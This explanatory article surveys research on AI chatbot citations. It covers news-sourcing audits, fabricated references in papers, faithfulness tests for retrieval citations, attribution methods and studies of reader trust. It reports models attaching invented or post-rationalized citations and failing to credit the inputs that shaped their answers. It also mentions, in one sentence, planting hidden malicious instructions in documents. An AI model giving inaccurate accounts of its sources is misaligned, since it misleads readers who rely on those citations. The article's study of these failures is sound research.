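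The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) ran the largest study of AI answers to news questions in 2025. In May and June, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Their journalists judged 2,709 answers in 14 languages and found a significant problem in 45%. Significant sourcing problems were the most common, appearing in 31% of answers. These included sources that lacked the claim, missing sources and claims about sources that nobody could verify.

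| Assistant | Answers with a significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|
| Gemini | 72% |
| ChatGPT | 24% |
| Copilot | 15% |
| Perplexity | 15% |

Gemini gave no link to a specific page in 42% of its answers. It also often wrote phrases such as "according to Radio France" and then linked to another organisation or to nothing. The test may have encouraged this, because each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. The broadcasters also have an interest in how AI companies use their work. Even so, anyone can check their examples. When asked about the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico, Perplexity listed nine pages from the Belgian broadcaster VRT but referred to only three. The others included an article about a mumps outbreak in 2012. The Finnish broadcaster Yle calls such references "ceremonial citations".

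On the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with any significant problem fell from 51% in an earlier round to 37%. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quotes the 2025 results. In a newer test, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that the chatbots answered many of the questions accurately but were inconsistent in how openly they attributed claims to sources.

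Two other audits from 2025 broke answers into separate statements. DeepTRACE, by Pranav Narayanan Venkit and colleagues, examined AI search engines and deep research agents and found that between 40% and 80% of citations were accurate, depending on the system. SourceCheckup, by Kevin Wu and colleagues, tested seven models on 800 medical questions. For GPT-4o with web search, the cited pages failed to support about 30% of statements, and nearly half of the answers contained at least one unsupported statement.

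The share of statements supported by their citations is easy to confuse with the share of answers supported throughout. If each statement has a 95% chance of being supported, independently of the others, an answer with ten statements has about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of being fully supported. A system can therefore have mostly good citations and still give many answers that contain a bad one.

### Invented references in published work

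People who use chatbots do not always notice invented references. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a court penalised a New York lawyer who had filed a brief containing cases that ChatGPT made up. Invented references also appear in research papers.

Models that answer without looking anything up are especially prone to inventing citations. *GhostCite* (2026) found that 13 models invented between 14% and 95% of the citations they produced. The models cited famous papers correctly more often than obscure ones, and they were least accurate with recent papers.

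Maxim Topaz, who studies medical AI at Columbia University, used a chatbot to polish a commentary and checked the references, but a journal editor found an invented one that he had missed. His team then searched about 2.5 million biomedical papers and published the results in *The Lancet* in May 2026. According to the summary in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026), the team found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The share of papers containing a fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026. Journals had neither corrected nor retracted 98.4% of the affected papers, according to an interview with Topaz by Lin (2026) in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*.

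Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, arrived at a much larger number. They looked for the titles of 111 million references in academic databases and measured how many they couldn't find. Some references had always been impossible to match, because of typing errors or gaps in the databases, so they counted only the increase since chatbots became common:

hallucinated references ≈ unmatched references now − unmatched references expected from earlier years

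Four large collections of papers gained an estimated 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025, assuming that the trend up to August continued. In August, 0.27% of references were hallucinated in a sample of biomedical journal papers, and 1.91% in SSRN, a collection of working papers in social science and law. Most affected papers contained only a few. Peer review didn't remove many of them. When biology preprints with unmatched references were published, 85.3% of those references remained.

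The two studies' estimates are hard to reconcile. Papers in Zhao and colleagues' biomedical sample have about 51 references each, so their rate of 0.27% means roughly 1,400 hallucinated references per 10,000 papers. Topaz's team found about 57 per 10,000 in early 2026, in papers from the same archive. Differences in method explain at least part of the gap. Topaz's team counted references that its system had individually identified as fabricated, and will have missed some. Zhao and colleagues estimated a total without identifying which references were fake.

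*Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) shows that an automatic count of untraceable citations can be far too high. In January 2026, İlter reported that 17% of the citations in 50 survey papers on AI led nowhere. In November he corrected this to 0.14%, or 13 of 9,012 references. When reading the references from PDF files, his software had lost spaces and added stray text to identifiers, which made genuine references look invented. None of the 939 citations he had first flagged was fabricated.

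That mistake would affect Zhao and colleagues' estimate less, because they subtract the errors from before chatbots. Their method would still count too many fabricated citations if authors had begun to cite more genuine works that the databases don't list. It would also miss citations that pair a real title with invented authors, because it checks only titles. There is good evidence for the rise, but its size is uncertain.

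Nine of the 13 fabrications that İlter found were "chimeric": they combined parts of real publications into one that doesn't exist. One gave the correct identifier for the paper Self-Refine, but invented the list of authors and added "with GPT-4" to the title. A reader who followed the identifier would reach a real paper and might well stop checking. Automatically comparing authors caught only two of the nine.

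Smaller counts show the same trend as the large ones. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) examined computing education research, and a person verified each suspicious reference. In papers from the only conference covered in both years, hallucinated references rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

### One-sided sources

An answer can mislead even if every citation in it is correct. Suppose six studies find that a drug works and four find that it doesn't. If a chatbot describes only three of the favourable studies and links to each accurately, its answer has perfect citation recall and precision. A reader who opens every link will find only studies that support the answer.

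In the BBC and EBU study, Gemini was asked how long Vladimir Putin had been president and cited two Kremlin pages and one from a Russian embassy. The journalist who judged the answer objected that these pages don't mention the two constitutional changes that allowed Putin to stay in office. When asked where the 2026 World Cup would take place, Copilot used only pages from FIFA, the organiser, and called the tournament a "historic event for global football". In both cases, the list of sources at least let a reader see where the information came from.

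The problem is more serious on disputed questions. DeepTRACE found that systems often answered debate questions by presenting only one side, with high confidence. Deep research agents were less overconfident than search engines but still very one-sided.

If 97 studies agree and three don't, an answer that cites three from each side misrepresents the evidence. To judge whether a selection of sources is fair, an auditor has to know what else the system could have cited, which takes a separate search of the literature.

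Source selection can also be biased against some researchers. Zhao and colleagues found that when hallucinated references named real researchers, those researchers had 68.8% more publications than the ones in comparable genuine references. The share of male names was also 6.4 percentage points higher, which they treat as suggestive. The genuine references in the same papers leaned towards prominent authors too. This may reflect the habits of the people who wrote the papers, but chatbots may also be recommending work that is already well known. Each of those genuine references could be correct, so a reader would have to compare many papers to see the pattern, just as bias in hiring shows up only across many decisions.

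### Tracing an answer to training text

Citations in RAG link to documents that the system retrieved for a particular question. They don't cover the text the model learned from in training, which is the source of answers it gives from memory. Most companies keep their training text secret, but the Allen Institute for AI publishes the text used to train its OLMo models. In 2025, Jiacheng Liu and colleagues at the institute released OLMoTrace, which searches several trillion tokens of that text in a few seconds.

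OLMoTrace looks for exact matches between an answer and the model's training text. Starting at each token in the answer, it finds the longest run of tokens that also occurs in that text. It highlights only the longest and most unusual runs, to filter out common phrases such as "on the other hand". It then displays training documents that contain each run, with the ones most relevant to the whole answer first.

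A match proves that those words were in the training text, so the model could have learned from them, but not that the document caused the output. Suppose a model writes "the bridge opened in 1931" and OLMoTrace finds that phrase on a local history page. The model may have learned the date from a newspaper that printed "traffic first crossed in 1931", which a search for exact wording would miss. The model might also have put the sentence together from common phrases and guessed the year.

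A direct test would be to retrain the model without the history page and see whether the answer changes. Retraining takes far too much computation to do for every answer, and the result could still mislead, because removing one page may change nothing if 50 others give the same date.

A match is also weak evidence that a statement is true, because training text contains errors and fiction. A model can even combine exact matches into a false statement. For example, "Barack Obama was born in" and "Chicago" both occur in many genuine documents, but Obama was not born in Chicago.

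## Whether the cited source produced the answer

A citation can lead to a real page that fully supports a statement and still be a post-rationalization, meaning that the model attached it to an answer it already had. This makes no difference to a reader who only wants to check the statement, but it matters to anyone who wants to know why the model wrote it.

Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful if it meets three conditions:

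1. The cited document was among those the model received.
2. The document supports the statement.
3. The document causally affected the statement.

In their example about the capital of Germany, one document says that Berlin is the capital and another only praises the city's nightlife. If the model takes the answer from the first document and cites it, the citation is correct and identifies where the answer came from. If the model answers from its training and then finds a document that agrees, the same citation is correct but post-rationalized. The model might also answer from its training and cite the nightlife document just because it contains the word "Berlin", and that citation would be both post-rationalized and wrong.

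The faithful citation and the correct but post-rationalized one have the same text and link, so a researcher can't tell them apart by reading the output and has to change the documents to see how the model responds. Wallat and colleagues suggest two checks. If the researcher alters the relevant fact in the cited document, the model should either change its statement or get the old one from another source, such as a different document or its memory. If the researcher adds irrelevant documents and the answer stays the same, the citation should stay the same too. Failing either check is evidence that the citation is unfaithful, but a citation that passes both could still be unfaithful.

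### The planting test

Wallat and colleagues built an experiment on the second check. They used Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that the company Cohere trained to answer from retrieved documents. The questions came from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries with answers in Wikipedia, and the model received five passages for each one. The test has four steps:

1. The model answers a question and cites its passages.
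2. The researchers copy a short cited phrase, such as "Emperor penguin", and add it to a different passage.
3. The model answers the question again with the altered passage in its prompt.
4. The researchers check whether the model now cites the altered passage for that phrase.

The result depended heavily on which passage received the phrase:

| Passage that received the phrase | How often the model cited it for the phrase |
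|---|---|
| A random passage | 12% |
| A passage the model had judged relevant but had not cited | 57% |
| A passage the model had cited for something else | 55% |

The model doesn't always word its new answer the same way, and it repeated the old phrase in only 63% to 70% of cases. The percentages cover only those cases, so the 12% is 116 out of 936. The low figure for random passages suggests that matching words are usually not enough and that the passage also has to look relevant.

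Wallat and colleagues' summary, that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness, is too broad. The figure measures how often a phrase planted in one kind of passage misled the model, not the share of its ordinary citations that are unfaithful.

### Adding a control

The test also needs a comparison with what the model would have done if nobody had planted anything. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, add one:

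attributable rate = planted rate − control rate

The planted rate is how often the model cites the altered passage, and the control rate is how often it cites the same passage without the planted words. Khan and Bhuyan used a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and planted four consecutive words from one of the model's sentences.

On Natural Questions, the researchers planted the four words in a retrieved passage that the answer had not cited, and the model switched its citation to that passage in 52 of 371 cases. It did so in 0 of 371 cases without the words, so the rate attributable to them is 14.0%. The second count had to be zero because the model always chose its most probable token, so removing the words restored the original prompt and therefore the original answer.

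The control matters more when the altered passage is one that the answer already cites for another sentence. If any citation of that passage counts, the planted rate is 58 out of 69, or 84%, but the control rate is 69 out of 69 because the researchers had picked these passages for being cited. Planting the words made citations of these passages less common, so the 84% is not evidence of post-rationalization. When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations attached to the sentence that the words came from, the planted rate was 9 out of 69, or 13.0%, and the control rate was 0. Wallat and colleagues also looked for a citation of the same statement, so citations attached to other statements probably do not explain their 55%.

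The gap between 14.0% for Qwen and 57% for Command R+ doesn't show that Qwen cites more faithfully, because the studies planted different phrases, and Khan and Bhuyan counted every case, including those in which the phrase did not reappear.

They also tested three search agents that other researchers had made from the same Qwen model. Developers had trained these agents with reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers. The table gives attributable rates for retrieved passages that the answer had not cited:

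| Collection of questions | Original Qwen | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth (web pages) | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

None of the agents was detectably better than the original model. The only difference not easily explained by chance was R-Search's worse result on RAGTruth. The study could reliably detect differences of about seven percentage points, so it may have missed a smaller improvement. Khan and Bhuyan point out that the rewards never depended on which passage an agent cited, so an agent lost no reward by citing the wrong one. The agents also had to work from five fixed passages, and they might cite differently when they run their own searches.

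### What a moved citation proves

In one of Khan and Bhuyan's cases, the model correctly said that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited that summary, even though the article about Ledger was still in the prompt.

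This shows that surface wording can determine which passage a model cites, but not that the first answer came from memory. The model may have read the fact in the article about Ledger both times and attached the wrong citation number the second time, or it may have known the fact all along. The test can't distinguish these possibilities because it never changes the passage whose influence is in question.

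Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge another possible explanation, that citing the altered passage was an attempt to follow instructions. Their prompt told the model to answer only from the passages, and the altered passage does contain some of the answer's words. This explanation seems generous in the Ledger case, where the added fragment breaks off before naming a role, but the researchers did not check a sample by hand to see how often each explanation fits. They also always put the added words at the end of the passage, which may have made them unusually noticeable.

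A citation that stays in place also does little to prove that the source produced the answer, because a model that answers from memory and is good at finding a matching passage could pass the planting test every time.

### How a model decides to cite

Van Dort and Heuss used activation patching to look for the cause inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They asked the model for the capital of Uganda twice, once with a document saying that Kampala is the capital and once with an unrelated sentence of the same form. After "Kampala", the model could either open a square bracket, which starts a citation, or write a full stop. They measured how much each patch changed the model's preference for the bracket.

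Much of the decision to cite seems to depend on matching names. The first layer changes the hidden state for "Uganda" in the document, and later layers carry that information to "Uganda" in the question. The question is identical in both runs, but swapping the model's internal values at that word between runs was enough to restore or remove the citation. Those values seem to record that the name has already appeared in the document.

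No single component controls citing. Disrupting one attention component in the middle layers removed more than 60% of the preference for a citation, but restoring any one component usually brought back only 10% to 30%. The internal values at the answer, "Kampala", were not among the strongest influences on the citation. They would probably matter more if the model cited a document because it had taken the answer from there.

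This suggests that answering and citing are partly separate processes, but van Dort and Heuss did not trace how the model produced its answer, so they can't say how far the two overlap. Their comparison was also likely to highlight names, because the relevant and irrelevant documents had the same form and differed mainly in the names they contained. A document that mentions Uganda but not its capital would better test whether a matching name is enough.

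The researchers could partly control whether the model cited. Multiplying the outputs of the components that favour citations by 1.2 restored more than 90% of missing citations. Multiplying the outputs of components that citing depends on by 0.6 removed 9 of 13 unwarranted ones. On HotpotQA, a collection of questions that each need several documents, the original model cited exactly the right set for 0.1% of 6,808 questions. Strengthening the components raised this to only 2.4%, although some answers may have failed only because they named a document in words instead of using brackets. This kind of adjustment makes a model more likely to cite, but does not necessarily make its citations faithful.

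In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) had four models answer simple questions, such as the capital of France, and then asked them whether the answer came from the document or from the model's own knowledge. A model that post-rationalizes this second reply should look back for a document that fits the answer, so changing the document could change the reply. But the reply never changed when the researchers deleted or replaced the document after the answer.

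The researchers copied the stored keys and values for the question and answer from a run with a supporting document into a run with an irrelevant one. The model then always said that "Paris" came from the document, even though it had been given the irrelevant document. Its reply therefore depended on the stored keys and values, which later tokens use through self-attention, and not on a new search of the document.

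Those traces may only record that the document contained the answer, not that the model used it. Copying the stored values for the question alone was often enough to change the reply, which fits van Dort and Heuss's finding that the model registers a match before it writes the answer. But similar changes to the stored values while the model was answering often switched the answer itself between the document's version and the one the model remembered, so they have some connection with use. The experiment doesn't show how often such replies are accurate, because the researchers kept only runs in which the unedited model replied as expected.

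### Removing the source

A more direct test of whether a source affected an answer is to take it away. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, do this with a method much like LIME, except that it usually removes whole sentences from the supplied documents. After each random removal, software calculates how probable the model's original statement would be, and it then fits a weighted sum:

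log [p / (1 − p)] ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

Here p is the probability of the statement, and each v is 1 if its sentence is present and 0 if it is missing. Each w is a sentence's score, and b is a constant. The logarithm is needed because a weighted sum can go below 0 or above 1, while a probability can't. The fit also penalises large scores so that most become zero, since a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. This keeps the number of runs low. In one example, ContextCite needed 32 runs for 98 sentences, while removing them one at a time would take 98.

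Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the method on Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. Removing the sentences it scored highest lowered the probability of the statement at least as much as removing those chosen by attention, gradients or similarity of meaning. Attention did nearly as well on Llama but poorly on Phi.

ContextCite can identify text that influenced an answer without supporting it, which a correct citation can't do. If a model misreads a sentence and writes something false, there may be no source that supports the statement, but removing the misread sentence should still make the model less likely to write it. In another test, the researchers hid malicious instructions in documents, and ContextCite ranked the hidden text as the strongest influence more than 95% of the time. If the model answers from memory, no sentence should score high.

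The method works less well when two sources say the same thing. Suppose two passages give the year a bridge opened, and the model gives that year with a probability of 0.95 if it has either passage or both, and 0.20 if it has neither. A test that deletes one passage at a time would give both a score of zero. ContextCite does better because it sometimes removes both. On its logarithmic scale, the difference between 0.95 and 0.20 is about 4.3. Without the penalty, each passage would get half of that, about 2.2, while a passage that was the only source would get the full 4.3.

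In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters in long documents, where the text often repeats a figure from a chart. They first hid only the place a benchmark lists as a fact's source, then every place they had found that states the fact. In four models, between 41% and 56% of the correct answers stayed correct when only the listed source was hidden but became wrong when all the known places were hidden. The samples were small, with 25 to 32 correct answers per model. When they ran ContextCite on documents with copies, the listed source got only about a third of its usual score, and the rest of the credit went to the copies.

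Removing passages from a document can show whether a particular passage was necessary and whether the answer depends on the document containing a fact. Yuan and colleagues point out that it can't show which of two copies of the fact the model used. Facts learned in training cause the same problem, because a model that has learned the capital of Germany will still answer "Berlin" without the document, even if it took the answer from the document the first time.

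Removing a document can also reveal influential sources that the model did not cite. *ProvenAI* (Faizan and Alharthi, 2026) describes a small model that was asked whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. Its citations passed a check against the benchmark's list of sources, but removing one cited document had little effect, while removing any of seven uncited documents changed the output. This example is only an illustration. The software counts changes in wording as influence, and it sets its threshold so that about half of the documents in any answer count as influential.

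### Training models to credit what changed the answer

Removal tests can also provide the correct labels for training. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, asked models questions that came with a suggested answer from the user, and told them to end with a line naming any supplied information they had relied on. They then asked each question four more times without the suggestion. A suggestion counted as influential if the model adopted it but gave the same answer at most once without it. It counted as not influential if the model rejected it, or gave that answer at least three times anyway. The score is:

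balanced accuracy = (share of influential suggestions credited + share of other suggestions not credited) / 2

A model scores 0.50 if it always credits the suggestion or if it never does. Eleven leading models scored between 0.50 and 0.66. Nine of them credited only 1% to 31% of the suggestions that influenced their answers. GPT-5 mini credited 71%, but it also credited 65% of the suggestions that had made no difference, so its score is (0.71 + 0.35) / 2 = 0.53.

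Zhou and colleagues then trained four smaller open models on their own answers, changing only the last line to match the result of the removal test. Qwen3-8B's score rose from 0.49 to 0.86, and all four models reached at least 0.85. The training also covered retrieved passages, the output of software tools and answers from another AI. This breadth mattered because a version of Qwen3-8B trained only on user suggestions became worse at crediting tools, with its score falling from 0.72 to 0.53.

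Rewarding search agents for correct answers had little effect on how well they cited sources, whereas training models directly on what changed the answer improved citation a great deal. The method is still far from complete. When the prompt contained two pieces of information that supported different answers, the trained models generally scored between 0.75 and 0.79. A model trained this way also learns not to credit a document that merely confirmed the answer it would have given anyway, even if it used that document while answering.

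### Whether faithfulness matters

Some researchers think a citation only needs to support the statement. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) propose testing this by asking whether an ordinary reader would agree that, according to the source, the statement is true. For example, a paragraph that gives George Harrison's date of birth and the release date of his first solo album supports the statement that he was 25 when it came out, because a reader can work out his age from the two dates. The test does not depend on how the system arrived at 25.

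That standard is enough for verifying a claim. If a reader opens the document about Berlin and finds that the city is the capital of Germany, the claim is verified whether the model took the answer from the document or from its training.

Showing that a source supports an answer is not enough to explain why the model gave it. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, distinguish sources that support an output from sources that helped to cause it, and argue that some uses need both. A lawyer who drafts a document with a language model needs sources showing that the draft complies with local law, but may also need to know which training documents it borrowed from. They add that when a cited fact turns out to be wrong, a method that only finds supporting sources gives developers little help in correcting the model.

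Wallat and colleagues also want faithfulness for verification, at least in law and medicine, where the documents are complicated and it can be hard to tell whether they support an answer. But their definition requires a faithful citation to be correct as well, so anyone trying to establish faithfulness still has to read the source to check that it supports the answer, and then run a causal test.

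Faithfulness helps predict what a system will do when its sources change. Suppose a hospital's chatbot gives the right dose of a drug and cites the hospital's guideline, and the hospital then lowers the dose in the guideline. If the chatbot reads the dose from the guideline, it will give the new one, but if it learned the old dose in training and cited the guideline only because it matched, it may keep giving the old one. Before the change, the answer and its correct citation would have been the same in either case. The hospital could find out which kind of chatbot it has by changing the dose in a test copy of the guideline and asking again.

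## How explanations and citations affect readers' trust

A hospital can test its chatbot before anyone relies on it, but a doctor or patient usually has to decide whether to accept a single answer based on what comes with it, such as an explanation, a few links or a confidence score. Researchers judge these aids by whether they lead to appropriate reliance, which means accepting an AI system's right answers and rejecting its wrong ones.

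An aid can increase trust and still make reliance less appropriate. In this invented example, an explanation makes readers more willing to accept any answer:

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the explanation | 80% | 40% | 40 points |
| With the explanation | 90% | 60% | 30 points |

Readers now accept more right answers, but their acceptance of wrong answers has risen even more, so they have become worse at telling the two apart.

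Whether an explanation leads readers to make more mistakes overall depends on how often the chatbot is right. Suppose it answers 100 yes-or-no questions, and readers who reject an answer choose the opposite one. Without an explanation, they accept 80% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. With an explanation, they accept 90% and 60%. If 50 of the chatbot's answers are right, the explanation lowers readers' score from 70 to 65. If 90 are right, it raises their score from 78 to 85, although they accept six wrong answers instead of four. Someone who accepted everything would score 90. A high score with an accurate chatbot is therefore little evidence that readers can spot its errors, an ability that matters most when a single error could cause serious harm.

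### Explanations and sources compared

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment comparing explanations and links with 308 American adults. Each person answered eight hard questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. A fictional AI system called Theta suggested an answer to each question, and half of its suggestions were wrong. Some suggestions came with a one-paragraph explanation written by ChatGPT, some with three links from Perplexity, some with both and some with neither. Participants could open the links but had to agree not to search the web themselves.

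| What came with Theta's answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

With no aid, people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. The researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot study answered correctly, so the wrong answers probably sounded more plausible.

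Explanations raised acceptance of right answers by 11 percentage points and of wrong answers by 4.6, but Kim and colleagues report no significant difference between the two increases. Links raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones, as an aid should. Adding an explanation to the links raised acceptance of wrong answers again, to 76.9%.

Providing links alone could be worse for readers if the chatbot were more accurate. If readers behaved the same way with a model that was right 90% of the time, they would choose correctly about 74% of the time with both aids and 69% with only links. But they might behave differently if they knew the model was that accurate.

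All of Theta's links led to real, relevant pages that were mostly accurate, whereas audits of commercial systems have found many citations that don't support the claims they accompany. Kim and colleagues warn that bad links could make a wrong answer look more trustworthy.

Some of the wrong explanations contradicted themselves. The one about Brazil answered "yes" but gave the country's population as around 213 million out of about 430 million, which is roughly half. People accepted 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent. The contradictions arose by chance in only three of the 12 wrong explanations, so other features of those questions may account for part of the difference.

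In an earlier part of the study, 16 people thought aloud while using ChatGPT. Nine of them believed its responses explained, at least partly faithfully, how it had reached its answers. One participant thought a citation implied "I'm giving you this information because it came from this source". Opening the link can't confirm that, because a post-rationalized citation, which is added to support an answer the model has already reached, leads to the same page. Three participants who knew a lot about language models firmly rejected the idea that ChatGPT could explain how it arrived at an answer.

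### Random citations

A citation might increase trust just by being there. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of this in which 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Depending on the group, the answers had zero, one or five citations. Some participants got citations to pages that a search engine had found for the answer, and others got random pages found for other people's questions. Each citation appeared as a number, and readers had to move the mouse over it to see the web address.

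Average trust was 7.73 with no citation, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. After adjusting for age, education and other characteristics, Ding and colleagues estimate that a relevant citation added 0.39 points and a random one about 0.13. They write in their summary that trust increased even when citations were random, but they report no direct test comparing random citations with no citations across all answers. They also treat about 3,000 ratings as independent, although each person gave ten, which makes the results look more certain than they are. The experiment is reasonable evidence that citations slightly increase trust, but weak evidence that random ones do.

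The 2025 conference paper *The Effects of Citations and Confirmation Bias on Trust in Chatbots* suggests that citations may not affect trust on politically controversial topics.

Ding and colleagues did not measure whether the answers were right, so their trust ratings can't show whether reliance was appropriate. Participants moved the mouse over a citation in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had one, or about 10%, so most participants shown random citations seldom saw where the links led. People who checked more tended to give lower trust ratings, probably because they were already doubtful.

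### How often people open the links

Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, analysed records of ordinary browsing by 900 American adults in March 2025. Google showed an AI Overview, a summary written by a language model, on about 18% of their search pages. People clicked a source cited in the summary on about 1% of visits to those pages. The count covers only the first three cited links, so it may miss a few clicks.

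Other studies have found higher click rates. The Decoder's *Google's AI answers are changing user behavior* describes a usability test of the same feature, in which people clicked links in the summary 7.4% of the time on desktops and 19% on phones. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. ChatGPT's references got the most attention, with a click rate of about 12%.

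| Setting | How often people opened cited links |
|---|---|
| Everyday Google searches (Chapekis and colleagues) | About 1% |
| Students judging ChatGPT's answers (Ouyang and Narechania) | About 12% |
| Online experiment (Kim and colleagues) | 26% |
| Participants thinking aloud on a video call (Kim and colleagues) | 64% |

These studies differ in many ways, but people seem to check more when a researcher asks them to judge answers or watches them do it. Links may therefore help less in everyday use than they did in Kim and colleagues' experiment.

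A low click rate doesn't prove that people trust AI too much. Many searches are trivial, and people can check an answer without using its links. Search Engine Land describes a study by the user-research firm Nielsen Norman Group in which even heavy users of AI cross-checked with Google or visited other pages, though the study had only nine participants.

Whether people check the wrong answers matters more. Participants in Kim and colleagues' study checked wrong answers no more often than right ones. Without an explanation, they opened links for 28.2% of right answers and 27.9% of wrong ones. With an explanation, they opened links for 25.0% of right answers and 22.1% of wrong ones.

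When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link chose the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't open them. This gap may be partly because careful people both open links and think harder about the question. Even among those who opened a link, 63% accepted the wrong answer, although the linked pages were mostly accurate.

A research review described in TechRepublic's *AI Chatbot Warnings May Not Stop Hallucinations, Researchers Say* distinguishes between doubting an answer, checking it, checking it successfully and acting on the result. It found that few studies measure doubt or checking directly, and that little research has examined the effect of citations.

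### What each aid requires of a reader

Only an expert can read attribution graphs and other traces of a model's internals, and doing so sometimes takes hours, so a doctor with a patient waiting can't use them. These traces also don't show whether an answer is true.

A written explanation is the easiest aid to use because people only have to read it, but it can also easily mislead them. Someone who asks a question usually doesn't know the answer, so they may not notice a false statement in the explanation. They can catch a contradiction like the one about Brazil with simple arithmetic, but they can't catch false statements this way if the statements are consistent with each other. An explanation that helps people predict a model's other answers may not help them judge whether this one is right.

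Checking a citation takes a click, time and enough knowledge to understand the source. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people spent an average of 2.11 minutes on a question when they opened a link and 1.08 minutes when they had links but didn't open them. A medical paper would take much longer. Knowledge matters too. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, a study by Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) that used difficult medical questions, one participant reported verifying answers carefully through web searches and feeling very confident, but got only half of them right, no better than guessing would have done on average.

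### Making answers easier to check

Showing the relevant passage beside the claim can reduce the effort of checking a citation. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) describes designs in which clicking a citation opens a panel with excerpts from the web page, so the reader doesn't have to search the whole page. Ouyang and Narechania's results suggest that people would use something like this, because they hovered over references to see a preview more often than they clicked (about 22% versus 12% for ChatGPT).

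Showing the cited passage beside a claim would make it easier for readers to notice when the source doesn't support it, for example when a page about Berlin's nightlife doesn't identify Germany's capital. But people who hover over a citation may not read the preview, and neither result shows that excerpts help people reject wrong answers. The system also chooses the excerpt and could leave out a qualification in the next paragraph. An accurate quotation from an unreliable page could make a false claim more convincing.

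Another approach is to show how uncertain the model is. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) describes experiments by Ruth Cohen and colleagues in which people caught 16.2% of an AI system's mistakes when it gave a fluent explanation, but 37.5% when it gave only its estimated probability of being right. The first version of their paper called this a "Persuasion Paradox". Their August 2026 revision has a more cautious title and reports that differences between the four kinds of support they tested were not statistically significant (p = 0.055), so this experiment doesn't establish that a probability is the better aid, though it may well be.

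Villavicencio and colleagues tested whether more detailed information about uncertainty would help. They gave 192 people eight medical questions with answers from a language model, half of them wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information and another saw a single score for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, and a fourth saw the answer with uncertain words shaded red. The shading used this score:

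word uncertainty = 1 − exp(average log-probability of the word's tokens)

If a word has two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, for example, its uncertainty is 0.4.

The shading made people more likely to accept both right answers (from 82.7% to 88.6%) and wrong ones (from 51.7% to 57.3%), so they were hardly any better at telling them apart. The diagram led people to open fewer links and do fewer web searches, perhaps because they felt the answer had already been checked. The paper's text and table give different click rates, so the size of the drop in clicks is unclear. None of the displays significantly changed the share of questions people got right, which was 65.7% without uncertainty information and between 61.7% and 64.8% with it.

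Displays that shade uncertain words depend on the accuracy of the underlying scores, and models often assign high probabilities to wrong answers. An answer's probability does little to reveal errors like "Chicago" for Obama's birthplace, so a display might leave the word unshaded and reassure a reader who would otherwise have checked.

A more specific warning can make an error easy to confirm. One of Microsoft's examples of design for appropriate reliance is an AI critique of a list that a model had tried to alphabetize. The critique is that "evolve" should come after "estimate", which readers can check at a glance. Few medical or legal errors are that easy to confirm, but a warning could still identify the doubtful claim and quote the passage that conflicts with it.
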